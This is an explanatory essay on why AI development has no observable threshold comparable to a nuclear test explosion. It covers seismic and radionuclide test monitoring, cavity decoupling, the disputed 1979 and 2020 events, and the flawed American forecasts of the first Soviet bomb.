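# Why AI Development Has No Equivalent of a Nuclear Test Explosion, and What That Means for Judging and Monitoring Rivals

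## What does a nuclear test tell other states, and what is missing in AI?

A test explosion is the deliberate detonation of a nuclear device to see whether it works. The United States carried out the first one near Alamogordo, New Mexico, in July 1945, and governments have since treated a country's first test as the moment it joins the nuclear powers. Artificial intelligence (AI) has no such event, because a developer can give a model a major new ability by training it further, or by changing the software around it, without producing any sign that outsiders would be sure to notice. This is a practical problem for strategists who expect advanced AI to shift the balance of power as the bomb did, since a state that wants to deter a rival, keep pace with it or reach an agreement with it has to know how far the rival has progressed.

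### What a first test does

A successful first nuclear test with a yield, or energy release, of several kilotons (thousands of tonnes of TNT) shows the builders that their design works and shows rivals that the state can build a bomb. It also gives the achievement a definite date and makes it known to everyone at once. These four effects usually occur together, but in some historical cases one or another was absent.

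A test shows the builders whether their design works. The political scientist Hymans argued in *When Does a State Become a "Nuclear Weapon State"?* (2010) that American scientists and policymakers would not have been confident that they had a usable bomb without the Alamogordo explosion. Not every design needs a test. The Alamogordo device was an implosion bomb, in which conventional explosives squeeze a plutonium core. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima three weeks later was a simpler uranium "gun-type" weapon, and nobody had exploded one before. Mian (2016) starts from this fact in questioning how far a ban on test explosions would restrain a state that wants its first weapon. A test can also show the builders that more work is needed. India's 1974 device yielded perhaps 2 to 4 kilotons, and according to Hymans, Indian scientists then considered another test technically necessary before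 any weapon entered the arsenal.

A nuclear test gives rivals evidence that is hard to dispute. Before a test, foreign estimates rest on inferences about materials, designs and intentions, which officials can bend to suit a policy. An explosion of several kilotons makes this much harder. A test can also expose a state's weakness. North Korea's first test, in October 2006, yielded between 0.2 and 1 kiloton, and Hymans read it as a sign that the country did not yet have a working bomb. Even a clear success does not prove that a state has an arsenal. After its 1998 tests, India still needed at least a year's work before it could credibly claim a force that it could assemble and use in an emergency. Hymans considers this delay an advantage because it gives other governments some time to think before the weapons are ready.

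The date of a test matters because weapons programs advance gradually. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) places states on a continuum. At one end are states with a general technical capacity that would take more than two years to turn into a weapon. Further along are states that could have a device within roughly three to six months of deciding to build one, then states with finished components awaiting assembly, and finally states with warheads on missiles or aircraft. Levite and Dalton found that analysts disagree about which activity would show that a state has reached the stage just short of a weapon. Candidates include enriching uranium above 20 percent and experimenting with imploding heavy metals. A test provides one definite date in this gradual process, though usable weapons may not arrive at the same time. By Levite and Dalton's account, India probably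 decided to manufacture weapons only in the late 1980s or early 1990s, well over a decade after its first explosion.

Finally, a public test gives every government the same fact, and each knows that the others have it. Hymans describes the first test as the obvious "focal point" for dividing nuclear from non-nuclear states, a marker that people settle on because they expect everyone else to. One government's classified estimate cannot serve as such a marker, because a government that acts on it must first persuade its allies and its own legislature. Publicity is also central to classical deterrence theory, in which a weapon deters nobody if the adversary does not know about it. But a state can choose to avoid publicity. The Soviet Union kept quiet about its first explosion in 1949, which the United States discovered for itself. Most experts credit Israel with a large arsenal, but it has apparently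 never tested and does not acknowledge having the weapons, so there is no public proof of the arsenal and no test date to mark when Israel became a nuclear state.

### The explosion as a legal criterion

International law used the test to separate nuclear-weapon states from all others. Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, signed in 1968, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device before 1 January 1967. The treaty's main duties depend on this definition. Article I forbids nuclear-weapon states from giving nuclear weapons to anyone or helping other states make them. Article II forbids all other parties from acquiring them, and Article III requires those parties to accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to check that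 nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

The criterion meant that negotiators did not have to agree on how reliable a weapon must be, how many a state must own, or whether it must be able to deliver them. They only had to check which states had set off a nuclear explosion before the cutoff date, and five had: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. But the resulting category no longer matches the set of states that have nuclear weapons. Mishra (2020), in *Toward a Nuclear Recognition Threshold*, lists India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea as nuclear-armed states outside the treaty's definition, and finds that their status under international law is unclear.

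American sanctions law uses the same event as a trigger. Under the U.S. Code section *Nuclear reprocessing transfers, illegal exports for nuclear explosive devices*, the President must impose penalties "forthwith" on determining that a non-nuclear-weapon state, a term the statute defines by reference to Article IX, has detonated a nuclear device. The penalties include ending arms sales, military financing and most foreign aid, and banning American bank loans to the government concerned, except loans for food and farm goods. The President may delay them for up to 30 days in which Congress is in session, and Congress can then make a waiver possible. A separate provision, *Conduct resulting in termination of nuclear exports*, cuts off American nuclear exports to any such state that the President finds to have exploded a device since March 1978. The sanctions also cover a state that receives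 a finished device, or that seeks and obtains important design information for one, and the export ban also covers a state that breaks its safeguards agreement. Detecting these other violations requires intelligence about hidden conduct, whereas a detonation is a physical event that other countries can try to detect with instruments.

### How developers make and improve an AI model

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, a picture or software. It consists of a large network of simple units, and numbers called weights set how strongly each unit affects the next. During training, software runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong, so developers do not write the model's rules themselves. The finished weights can be copied like any other file.

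The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) divides AI development into stages. The first large training run, called pre-training, exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. It takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The word "compute" refers either to these chips or to the amount of calculation they perform. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

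Pre-training produces a "base model" with broad knowledge, which developers then refine through further training, called post-training. In fine-tuning, they train the model on a smaller, specialised dataset, such as a set of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, they reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, which works well where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding. Post-training generally needs less compute than pre-training but more human labour. Developers alternate between training and capability evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do, until they are satisfied with the results.

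Capability can also grow after training ends. A model that uses more compute on a problem, writing out intermediate steps before it answers, can often solve harder problems. Developers also build software around the model, called scaffolding, which might supply a memory, a web browser or the means to operate a computer. Scaffolding can turn a program that answers questions into an "agent" that pursues a goal over many steps. For most of the past decade, the largest advances came from bigger training runs. Bengio and colleagues report that since the beginning of 2025, gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use.

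Releasing a model to the public is a separate decision. Developers use some models only inside the company, and outsiders know little about them. In July 2025, an unreleased experimental OpenAI model solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad at gold-medal level. Outsiders learned of this because OpenAI announced it.

### AGI and superintelligence

Debates about AI and national security mostly concern two levels of capability that developers might reach. The first, artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely means AI that equals humans across a wide range of mental work. In 2018, OpenAI defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead proposes the standard of the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and measures it on a scale from 0 to 100 percent using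 tests that psychologists developed for people.

Whether a system counts as AGI depends on the definition. When OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen was ready to call it AGI. But the systems tested that year fell short of the standard of a well-educated adult, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), because they had wide knowledge but serious weaknesses elsewhere, including in long-term memory.

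The US Congress has nevertheless put the term "AGI" into law. Section 1535 of the FY2026 NDAA (2025), the annual defence act, ordered the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by April 2026. The committee's tasks include assessing any pursuit of AGI by US adversaries, and its report is due by 31 January 2027. The section defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI, so the committee has to work out what would count without a observable marker like the nuclear explosion specified in Article IX of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

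In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define superintelligence as "AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". They expect its military importance to come less from any single weapon than from how fast its owner could invent new ones, and they think a state that held it alone might gain complete dominance over the rest. To prevent this, they propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for such dominance. Much of the concern centres on intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human researchers, each generation building the next.

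### Two forms of the claim

In this debate, a threshold is a level of capability at which a rival's position changes enough to call for a response. Observability is how well an outsider can tell that someone has crossed it. The claim that AI has no equivalent of a nuclear test has two versions, one in which such a threshold exists and one in which it doesn't.

Iskander Rehman, a defence analyst, thinks the threshold is real but doubts that rivals would see it crossed. In an essay on AI and nuclear deterrence for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he lists "threshold observability" first among the differences between nuclear weapons and artificial superintelligence. He writes that strategists often assume great powers will know roughly how far their competitors have advanced and will recognise the critical point as it approaches. As counterexamples, he cites the surprises of the Soviet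 satellite Sputnik in 1957 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's low-cost models.

Rehman's main comparison is with the Soviet test of 1949. In the days and weeks after the explosion, weather aircraft carrying paper filters collected radioactive debris, which gave Washington physical evidence of the test. Some senior officials still refused to believe that the American monopoly was over until colleagues brought them further intelligence. Rehman expects no equivalent of the filters when someone first deploys a superintelligence. He thinks neither side is likely to have good enough intelligence to tell when this happens, or when AI systems have really begun to improve themselves. He expects recognition to come slowly and in stages, particularly if the system does not resemble human intelligence. He adds that the effects of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombings were immediate and visible to all,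 whereas even a very powerful AI might take years to change an economy or an army.

On this account, the builders might still learn what they have from their own evaluations, as the Manhattan Project did from the Alamogordo explosion, but their rivals would have no proof, no date and no shared public fact. Rehman thinks that people in general may take time to realise what they have made, so even the builders might not have a clear moment of recognition.

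When o3 came out, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agreed in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that a nuclear explosion "epitomizes observability", but argued that AGI is unobservable because no particular level of capability has special significance. If they are right, even the developer could not say when it had reached AGI, and better intelligence-gathering would not give its rivals a date.

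## How surely is a nuclear explosion detected?

Narayanan and Kapoor used the nuclear explosion as their model of an observable event. That is fair for an explosion of several kilotons, which instruments in many countries would record. For smaller explosions, certainty depends on the rock, what the testers did to hide the blast, and how close other countries can place their instruments. Experts still disagree about a flash recorded by a satellite in 1979 and a faint tremor in western China in 2020.

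### The monitoring network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It is not yet in force because nine of the 44 states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. The treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, already runs the International Monitoring System (IMS), the worldwide sensor network that the treaty calls for. In February 2026 the CTBTO (2026) counted 307 certified facilities in operation out of a planned 337. *A new era of nuclear test verification*, in Physics Today, reports that almost 90 percent of the network was already running in August 2014, so it has grown little since then.

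CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System* describes the network's four kinds of sensor. Seismic stations, 50 primary and 120 auxiliary, measure shock waves in the ground and are the main means of finding underground tests. Eleven hydroacoustic stations are enough to detect underwater explosions because sound can cross whole oceans. Sixty infrasound stations pick up atmospheric sound waves too low for people to hear. Eighty radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases, and 16 laboratories help to identify what they collect. A single explosion may set off more than one kind of sensor. The network also records earthquakes, meteors and industrial accidents, including the Beirut port explosion of 2020.

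A seismic station has to distinguish a distant explosion from the constant slight trembling of the ground. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, explains the standard method. Software compares the average ground motion over a short period with the average over a longer one, and flags a possible signal when the ratio passes a set level. Some stations are arrays of many sensors. Combining their readings partly cancels random noise, so an array of 16 sensors can in theory detect signals four times weaker than a single sensor can. Other software then looks for signals at several stations that could have come from the same place at the same time, and analysts review the results.

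### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

An underground explosion pushes the rock outward in every direction, producing strong compressional waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock along their direction of travel. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, producing relatively strong shear waves, which move the rock from side to side. Analysts therefore compare the sizes of the two kinds of wave to tell explosions from earthquakes. Tibi's *Discrimination of seismic events (2006-2020) in North Korea Using P/Lg amplitude ratios* applies a comparison of this kind to North Korea's six declared tests and to other events in the country, including two of magnitude 3.6 to 3.8 that occurred more than 300 kilometres from the test site. Depth is another clue, since many earthquakes start far deeper than anyone can drill.

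These comparisons work best when several stations in different directions record the event clearly. An earthquake sends out stronger waves in some directions than in others, so a single station may receive strong compressional waves and weak shear waves. If the signal is faint, background noise may also hide the shear waves.

Even a perfect seismic record can only show that something exploded. Mines and quarries use large amounts of chemical explosive, and seismic waves do not reveal whether the energy came from chemicals or splitting atoms. Radioactive debris is decisive because nuclear fission creates isotopes that no chemical explosion can make. Xenon is the most useful evidence of an underground test because it is a gas that hardly reacts with anything, so it can escape through cracks in the rock. Some of its radioactive forms decay within hours or days, so finding them means fission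 took place recently. Nuclear reactors and factories that make medical isotopes also release xenon, so analysts have to compare the proportions of the different forms and use weather records to trace the air back to its source.

The debris may also arrive late or not at all. The network detected xenon from North Korea's 2013 test only about eight weeks after the explosion, and it detected none that analysts could link to the 2009 test. Few people doubted the 2009 test, because the seismic waves were strong and came from a known test site, and North Korea had announced the explosion. A lack of debris is therefore weak evidence that no test took place.

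### From magnitude to yield

The CTBTO (2026) states that its network can detect nuclear tests with a yield of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 percent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. To relate this figure to what a seismic station measures, seismologists use formulas that link yield to magnitude. They developed these partly from Soviet tests in eastern Kazakhstan. Ringdal and Marshall (1989), for example, studied 96 explosions at the Shagan River site there, using magnitude and two other measures of the size of each explosion. A common formula for explosions in hard rock is

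m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

where m is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. Each tenfold increase in yield adds 0.75 to the magnitude. A yield of 500 tonnes is 0.5 kilotons, whose logarithm is about −0.30, so the magnitude is 4.45 − 0.23, or about 4.2.

The formula can also be used to estimate yield from magnitude. North Korea's first test, in 2006, had a magnitude of about 4.1 in the CTBTO's catalogue, which gives a yield of about 340 tonnes, within the range of 0.2 to 1 kiloton that Hymans cites. Its detection suggests that the network can sometimes detect explosions smaller than its stated limit. A magnitude of 2.75, the figure at issue in the Chinese case, gives a yield of only 5.4 tonnes.

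These results assume that the explosive is in close contact with hard rock and that the rock carries seismic waves as well as the rock in eastern Kazakhstan does. In Nevada, where the ground absorbs more of the energy, an explosion of the same yield registers several tenths of a magnitude lower. If explosions at another site registered 0.4 lower, a magnitude of 2.75 would mean 18 tonnes instead of 5.4. The formula is also based on much larger explosions, so applying it to a few tonnes extrapolates far beyond the data. The magnitude itself may also be uncertain, particularly when it comes from one station.

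Analysts can detect much smaller explosions where they have records of earlier ones. Two explosions at nearly the same place produce waves of nearly the same shape, so software can search new data for a match with an old record, even when the new signal is close to the noise level. Kitov estimates that this technique lowers the detection threshold by a factor of ten. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a 2020 report by Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, who thought the IMS might detect explosions of a few tonnes or less at known test sites.

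In North Korea, for example, the Swedish physicist Lars-Erik De Geer proposed, from traces of radioactive material in the region's air, that the country had carried out small secret tests in April and May 2010. Richards (2015) reported that no explosion above about one tonne took place near the test site on the five days De Geer had suggested, unless the testers had muffled it. But the seismologists Miao Zhang and Lianxing Wen then argued that there had been a small nuclear test on 12 May, a day after the last of those dates. Even with better instruments, researchers still disagreed about whether a test had taken place.

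### Hiding a test in a cavity

The main way to hide an underground test is decoupling, or setting off the device in a large cavity. When a bomb explodes in a tightly packed hole, it crushes the surrounding rock and passes much of its energy into seismic waves. In a cavity, the hot gas expands before it reaches the walls, so it puts much less pressure on them. Jeffrey Lewis, a nuclear weapons expert, told NPR (2026) that much of the energy then never enters the rock.

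The United States tried this in 1966 with a test called Sterling, in a salt dome near Hattiesburg, Mississippi. Engineers placed a device with a yield of about 380 tonnes in a cavity made by an earlier nuclear explosion. According to a 2012 US National Academy of Sciences study cited by Liang, the strongest decoupling on record, in a salt dome, reduced the apparent yield by a factor of 70. For other kinds of rock, the study gave a factor of 20 to 40. Spherical cavities work best, and Kitov puts the factor for long, tunnel-like ones at around 5 to 10.

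Using the formula above, a reduction by a factor of 40 lowers the magnitude by 1.20, and a factor of 70 lowers it by 1.38:

| Actual yield | Magnitude without a cavity | Apparent yield cut 40-fold | Apparent yield cut 70-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 kilotons | 5.33 | 4.13 | 3.95 |
| 1 kiloton | 4.45 | 3.25 | 3.07 |
| 500 tonnes | 4.22 | 3.02 | 2.84 |
| 100 tonnes | 3.70 | 2.50 | 2.32 |

In theory, then, even a bomb the size of the one dropped on Hiroshima could fall below the 500-tonne limit, but the cavity would have to be enormous. Kitov gives a radius of about 20 metres for a one-kiloton explosion. The volume has to grow in proportion to the yield, so 15 kilotons would need a radius of nearly 50 metres and the removal of about half a million cubic metres of rock, which satellites might detect. Gas could also leak through cracks in hard rock and reveal the test. Kitov considers thick layers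 of salt the best place to contain it. Decoupling is therefore much more practical for a test of a few hundred tonnes than for one of many kilotons.

### The flash of 22 September 1979

On 22 September 1979, an American Vela satellite, launched to watch for nuclear tests above ground, recorded a double flash of light over the far south of the Atlantic or Indian Ocean. A nuclear explosion in the air gives off a very short flash, dims as its shock wave heats the air around it until light can't pass through, and then brightens again as the shock wave cools. Vela satellites had recorded about forty earlier double flashes, and all had proved to be nuclear tests. The new signal looked like an explosion of perhaps 2 or 3 kilotons. No country claimed it, and suspicion fell on Israel and South Africa, acting separately or together.

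The Carter administration asked a panel of scientists led by Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to examine the evidence. In 1980 the panel concluded that the flash was probably not a nuclear explosion, although its members could not rule one out. The satellite had two light sensors, and their readings of the second flash differed in a way the panel did not expect from a distant explosion. The panel thought it more likely that a tiny meteoroid had hit the satellite and fragments had reflected sunlight into the sensors. Air Force planes had also searched for radioactive debris and found none.

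Many government scientists and intelligence analysts disagreed. The Naval Research Laboratory found underwater sounds consistent with an explosion near South Africa's Prince Edward Islands. The Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico had recorded an unusual disturbance in the upper atmosphere the same morning. Scientists also found traces of iodine-131, a product of fission, in the thyroid glands of sheep from southeastern Australia, where winds could have carried fallout. De Geer and Christopher Wright, an Australian researcher, re-examined the light signal, the iodine and the underwater sound in papers published in 2017 and 2018, and concluded that the event was a nuclear test.

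The published evidence makes a test more likely than a meteoroid, because a meteoroid would explain only the flash, and the sound and the iodine would have to be coincidences. But there is still no confirmed sample of debris from the site, and no country has admitted to a test. Today's network would have a much better chance of settling such a case, because it includes infrasound, hydroacoustic and radionuclide stations that did not exist as a global system in 1979. Identifying the country responsible would still be harder, because a ship can carry a device to an empty stretch of ocean, whereas an underground test normally takes place on the tester's own territory.

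### The charge that China tested in June 2020

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a senior US State Department official, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to hide it. He also said that China was preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes. His speech, printed in the Conference's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026), contained no seismic data.

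The CTBTO replied the same day that its network had detected no event on that date with the characteristics of a nuclear test, and that later analysis had not changed this finding. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026), Ambassador Li Song cited the statement as full proof that the charge was "completely groundless". He accused Washington of inventing a pretext to resume its own tests, which President Trump had called for in October 2025. But the CTBTO's statement could not prove the charge groundless, because it also gave the network's detection limit as 500 tonnes, and a decoupled test could look far smaller.

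On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave more detail. He described a signal of magnitude 2.75 recorded at a monitoring station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from China's Lop Nur test site. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) quotes him as seeing "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. Newsday reported that six days later in Geneva he was more cautious and called it a "probable explosion". He said officials had compared the signal with those of past explosions and earthquakes, and that it did not look like mining.

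In a second statement, issued on 17 February, the CTBTO said that its network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 Greenwich time, and that this data alone was not enough to identify their cause. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why the CTBTO had not mentioned the events earlier. The two statements are compatible, since a network can record a tremor without finding the characteristics of a nuclear test in it, but the second gave China much less support than the first.

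Independent seismologists were also cautious. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, found that the compressional waves were strong relative to the shear waves, as they would be in an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from a single station, and NORSAR said a natural earthquake could produce the same pattern. NORSAR would neither confirm nor reject the American charge.

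Estimates of the explosion's size vary, partly because nobody knows whether there was a cavity. Osugi gives NORSAR's range as 3 to 15 tonnes, which includes the 5.4 tonnes from the formula above. Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology, told NPR it was perhaps tens of tonnes, or hundreds of tonnes and possibly a kiloton if the testers had used a large cavity. Correcting the formula's 5.4 tonnes for a 70-fold reduction gives about 380 tonnes, while correcting for the 20- to 40-fold reduction in rock other than salt gives about 110 to 220. Analysts disagree about which factor applies. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, consider the area suitable for decoupling because of its salt lake, but Liang notes that China's earlier tests there took place in granite and other rock.

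Rombach (2026), in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, gives the accusation more credit than most independent experts do, though he too calls the evidence inconclusive. He starts from an apparent yield of 10 tonnes, which he attributes to the State Department, and multiplies it by 20 to 40 to reach 200 to 400 tonnes. He argues that a blast of this size was probably nuclear, because permitted experiments with chemical explosives are smaller. The argument is circular, because that figure holds only if the blast was decoupled by a cavity, which is part of what the United States has to prove. Without a cavity, a few tonnes of explosive would be enough to produce the signal. Wright, who had argued for a nuclear test in the 1979 case, made this point in Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026), and added that nothing in the published signal was unique to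 a nuclear explosion or to the Chinese test site.

Rombach also sees the two tremors as a sign of an explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity. Explosions can cause such collapses, but two small earthquakes can also occur close together. The CTBTO's coordinates for the events are about 60 kilometres apart, and Osugi places them more than 100 kilometres from the test site. If those positions are accurate, the second tremor could not be the collapse of a cavity left by the first. They may well be inaccurate, because stations have trouble locating such weak signals, but then the seismic data cannot firmly place the first tremor at Lop Nur either.

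Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of the northern tunnel area at Lop Nur from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They point out that a test could have taken place elsewhere on the site, or in this tunnel without leaving a mark visible in the images. Kitov reprocessed three days of seismic data from the wider region with the waveform-matching technique. He found 30 small events, 12 of them on 22 June. None were in the CTBTO's reviewed catalogue apart from one larger event, which he considered too strong to be the alleged test. Most of the events took place during working hours, and he attributed them mainly to mining and other industry. He knew only the date of the alleged test, not the time, and analysts had yet to check the automatic results. His study shows that the standard catalogue omits many small tremors in this region, but it doesn't identify a nuclear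 test.

No government has announced finding radioactive debris from the event. The United States may have other evidence, such as air samples, intercepted conversations or images of equipment, but Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether it did. The signal could have come from an explosion or a small earthquake, and the public evidence does not prove that there was a nuclear explosion.

### Closer instruments and access to the site

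The United States has since been working on better ways to recognise decoupled tests. On 30 September 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the American weapons laboratories, set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at the Nevada test site. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026) reported that the aim was to improve detection of decoupled explosions like the one China had allegedly carried out. The explosives contained radioactive tracers, which let scientists study how gas escapes from such a blast. An earlier experiment at the site, in October 2023, used 16.3 tonnes of chemical explosive, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. That is about three times the amount the formula gives for the Chinese signal. Researchers recorded ground motion, low-frequency sound, electromagnetic waves and escaping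 gases. Such data can help them interpret a faint signal, but cannot replace a second good recording of the event itself.

That recording may already exist for the 2020 case. China's earthquake agency runs a large network of seismometers, but foreigners cannot see most of the data. Richards told Science that Chinese seismologists surely had relevant records, and he urged China to share them. Yeaw complained that China had refused to allow monitoring stations as close to Lop Nur as the ones the United States permits near its Nevada site. Several nearby stations could determine a tremor's position and depth, and show whether it sent out compressional waves in every direction.

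The treaty would also let inspectors visit a site to look for radioactive gas and to measure gravity, electrical resistance and sound waves for signs of a hidden cavity. It provides for formal consultations between the states concerned, and for voluntary notice of any chemical explosion above 300 tonnes. None of this is available until the treaty enters into force. Even then, its member states would make the final judgement about an event, and they might disagree about very small ones. Rodgers and Bermudez note that the treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. The United States holds that any self-sustaining chain reaction counts, however little energy it releases, but it is hard to tell from outside whether an experiment has produced one.

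Small tests can be useful to a state that already has nuclear weapons. The National Academy study, as Liang summarises it, found that tests below 100 tonnes could help with safety and with simple low-yield designs, and that tests between 100 tonnes and a kiloton could help improve more advanced ones. A state that has never tested would find a test harder to hide, because it would have to build a cavity for an explosion whose size it cannot predict well, and the muffling could fail if the yield were much larger than expected. A state that wants to be recognised as a nuclear power has no reason to hide its first test. A first underground test of several kilotons is close to certain to be detected without access to the site, but a muffled test of a few hundred tonnes may remain in dispute for years unless foreign experts obtain nearby recordings, radioactive debris or entry to the site.

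## How well did states judge weapons programs without a test?

Until a country tests a weapon, foreign governments have to judge its program from what they can learn about its materials, factories and people. They have usually suspected the programs that existed, but have often been wrong about how large a program was and when it would produce a weapon. In 2002 American analysts described an Iraqi nuclear program that had in fact ended eleven years earlier. The Soviet atomic bomb is the best-documented case, because many of the American estimates are now public and can be compared with the date of the test, 29 August 1949.

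### American estimates of the first Soviet bomb

The task of predicting the Soviet bomb fell to the Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE), which became part of the CIA in 1947. Its first forecast, in October 1946, took up one paragraph of a longer paper on Soviet weapons, and the drafters called such work "at best educated guesswork". The CIA historian Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces the forecasts from there to the test:

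| Date of forecast | Earliest date for a bomb | Likely date |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| 15 December 1947 | 1951 | No date given, but doubtful before 1953 |
| 1 July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The last forecast came out five days before the explosion. Steury observes that further analysis had made the forecasts more precise and less accurate. Some people outside ORE were further off. In April 1947 General Leslie Groves and Robert Oppenheimer both thought the Soviet Union was still a decade away from a bomb, according to *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* (Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, 1996). Groves had run the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb program, and Oppenheimer had directed its Los Alamos laboratory. British intelligence came closer in July 1948, when it forecast January 1951.

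ORE's nuclear analysts were physicists and engineers, many of them from the Manhattan Project. They had hoped to follow Soviet work through published papers, but Soviet secrecy made this impossible, so they turned to things they thought they could measure, above all uranium. The United States and Britain controlled most of the known rich ore, which was at least 50 percent uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 percent. Western governments had also restricted exports of equipment that could help process it. The analysts concluded that, whatever Soviet scientists knew, a shortage of uranium would hold their program back.

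The analysts also relied on the American timetable. In June 1947 they judged that the Soviet Union had at most a small experimental reactor, like the one American physicists had started in Chicago in December 1942. The Alamogordo test came 31 months after the Chicago reactor started. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, the date they named as the "absolute lower limit" for a Soviet bomb.

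Steury considers American experience a poor guide because Soviet scientists could read the official American account of the Manhattan Project, had German specialists and spies, and knew that a bomb would work. Burr (2009), a historian at the National Security Archive in Washington, reports that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two, though ORE believed that the spies had been no help. Even so, the American interval was almost exactly right. The first Soviet reactor started on 25 December 1946, and the test came 32 months later. In June 1947 the analysts did not know that the reactor was already running, so even their worst case was too late, though only by about five months. Their later forecasts were much worse, probably because they expected the uranium shortage and the export controls to slow the program further.

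### The calcium from Bitterfeld

American intelligence had evidence well before the test that the Soviet Union had more uranium than ORE believed. In December 1946 a chemical engineer reported in Berlin that a factory at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, had begun making 500 kilograms of calcium metal a day for shipment to the Soviet Union. Henry Lowenhaupt, one of the analysts who worked on the report, explains in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* that German industry had used calcium during the war to turn uranium oxide into uranium metal. Reactors that make plutonium for bombs use this metal as fuel.

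By mid-January 1947 other sources had confirmed the report and put the Soviet order at 30 tonnes a month, purified by distillation. American companies made only three to five tonnes a year for non-nuclear uses. Lowenhaupt's section and its British partners then looked for an innocent explanation. During the war Bitterfeld had made about 5 tonnes a month for radio tubes, but at a purity of only 95 percent, and the German railways had bought calcium alloys for bearings. They found no industry other than uranium production that needed so much distilled calcium. Uranium producers needed the purity because traces of boron and some other elements absorb neutrons and can stop a reactor from working.

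Analysts calculated from these shipments that the Soviet Union could be producing as much as 60 tonnes of uranium metal a month. ORE estimated that the country had 514 tonnes of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tonnes of uranium in reserves, which would have lasted less than four years at that rate. The analysts wrote in their report of 1 June 1947 that the calcium appeared to be for two plutonium reactors with a total power of 500 megawatts, and that the estimated ore could not support a project of that size. They trusted the ore figures and concluded that the program was going badly.

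An agent at Bitterfeld then supplied documents showing that three railcars of calcium had left on 26 July 1947 for Elektrostal, near Moscow. A German physicist who had gone there for a job interview had already reported that a team was producing uranium on an industrial scale. By the end of the year an American laboratory had analysed samples of the calcium and found it pure enough for nuclear use. A report on production up to December 1947, now in the National Security Archive, called it a "virtual certainty" that the metal was for processing uranium or thorium. By 1948 British intelligence was receiving box-by-box shipping figures. That July the CIA told President Truman that Soviet uranium reserves were larger than it had supposed, but it kept mid-1953 as the most probable date.

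The ore figures came from prewar geological surveys. According to Steury, by 1946 the Soviet Union was already mining deposits in the Urals that were poorer than the best Western ore but usable, and Western analysts had no direct evidence of these deposits.

Lowenhaupt blamed "hubris". He wrote that nobody had considered that Soviet engineers might be planning with full information and that the American estimate of their uranium might be too low. Steury suggests that analysts trained as scientists may have been uncomfortable with information from secret sources. He also thinks that ORE may have paid too little attention to the Soviet bomb, since none of its roughly 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to it. The June 1947 report supports hubris better than inattention, because analysts had worked out what the calcium implied before they overruled it.

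Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, finds a deeper cause in Americans' low opinion of Soviet science. In November 1945 Groves told a Senate committee that a Soviet bomb might take forty or fifty years. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, argued in a 1949 book that a dictatorship was badly suited to pioneering work. Houghton contrasts this with the wartime investigation of Germany. American leaders feared German physics, so they gave Groves broad powers to find out what the Germans were doing, and in 1944 his team discovered that Germany was far behind. American leaders had misjudged both countries' progress, but they made a serious effort to check only in the German case.

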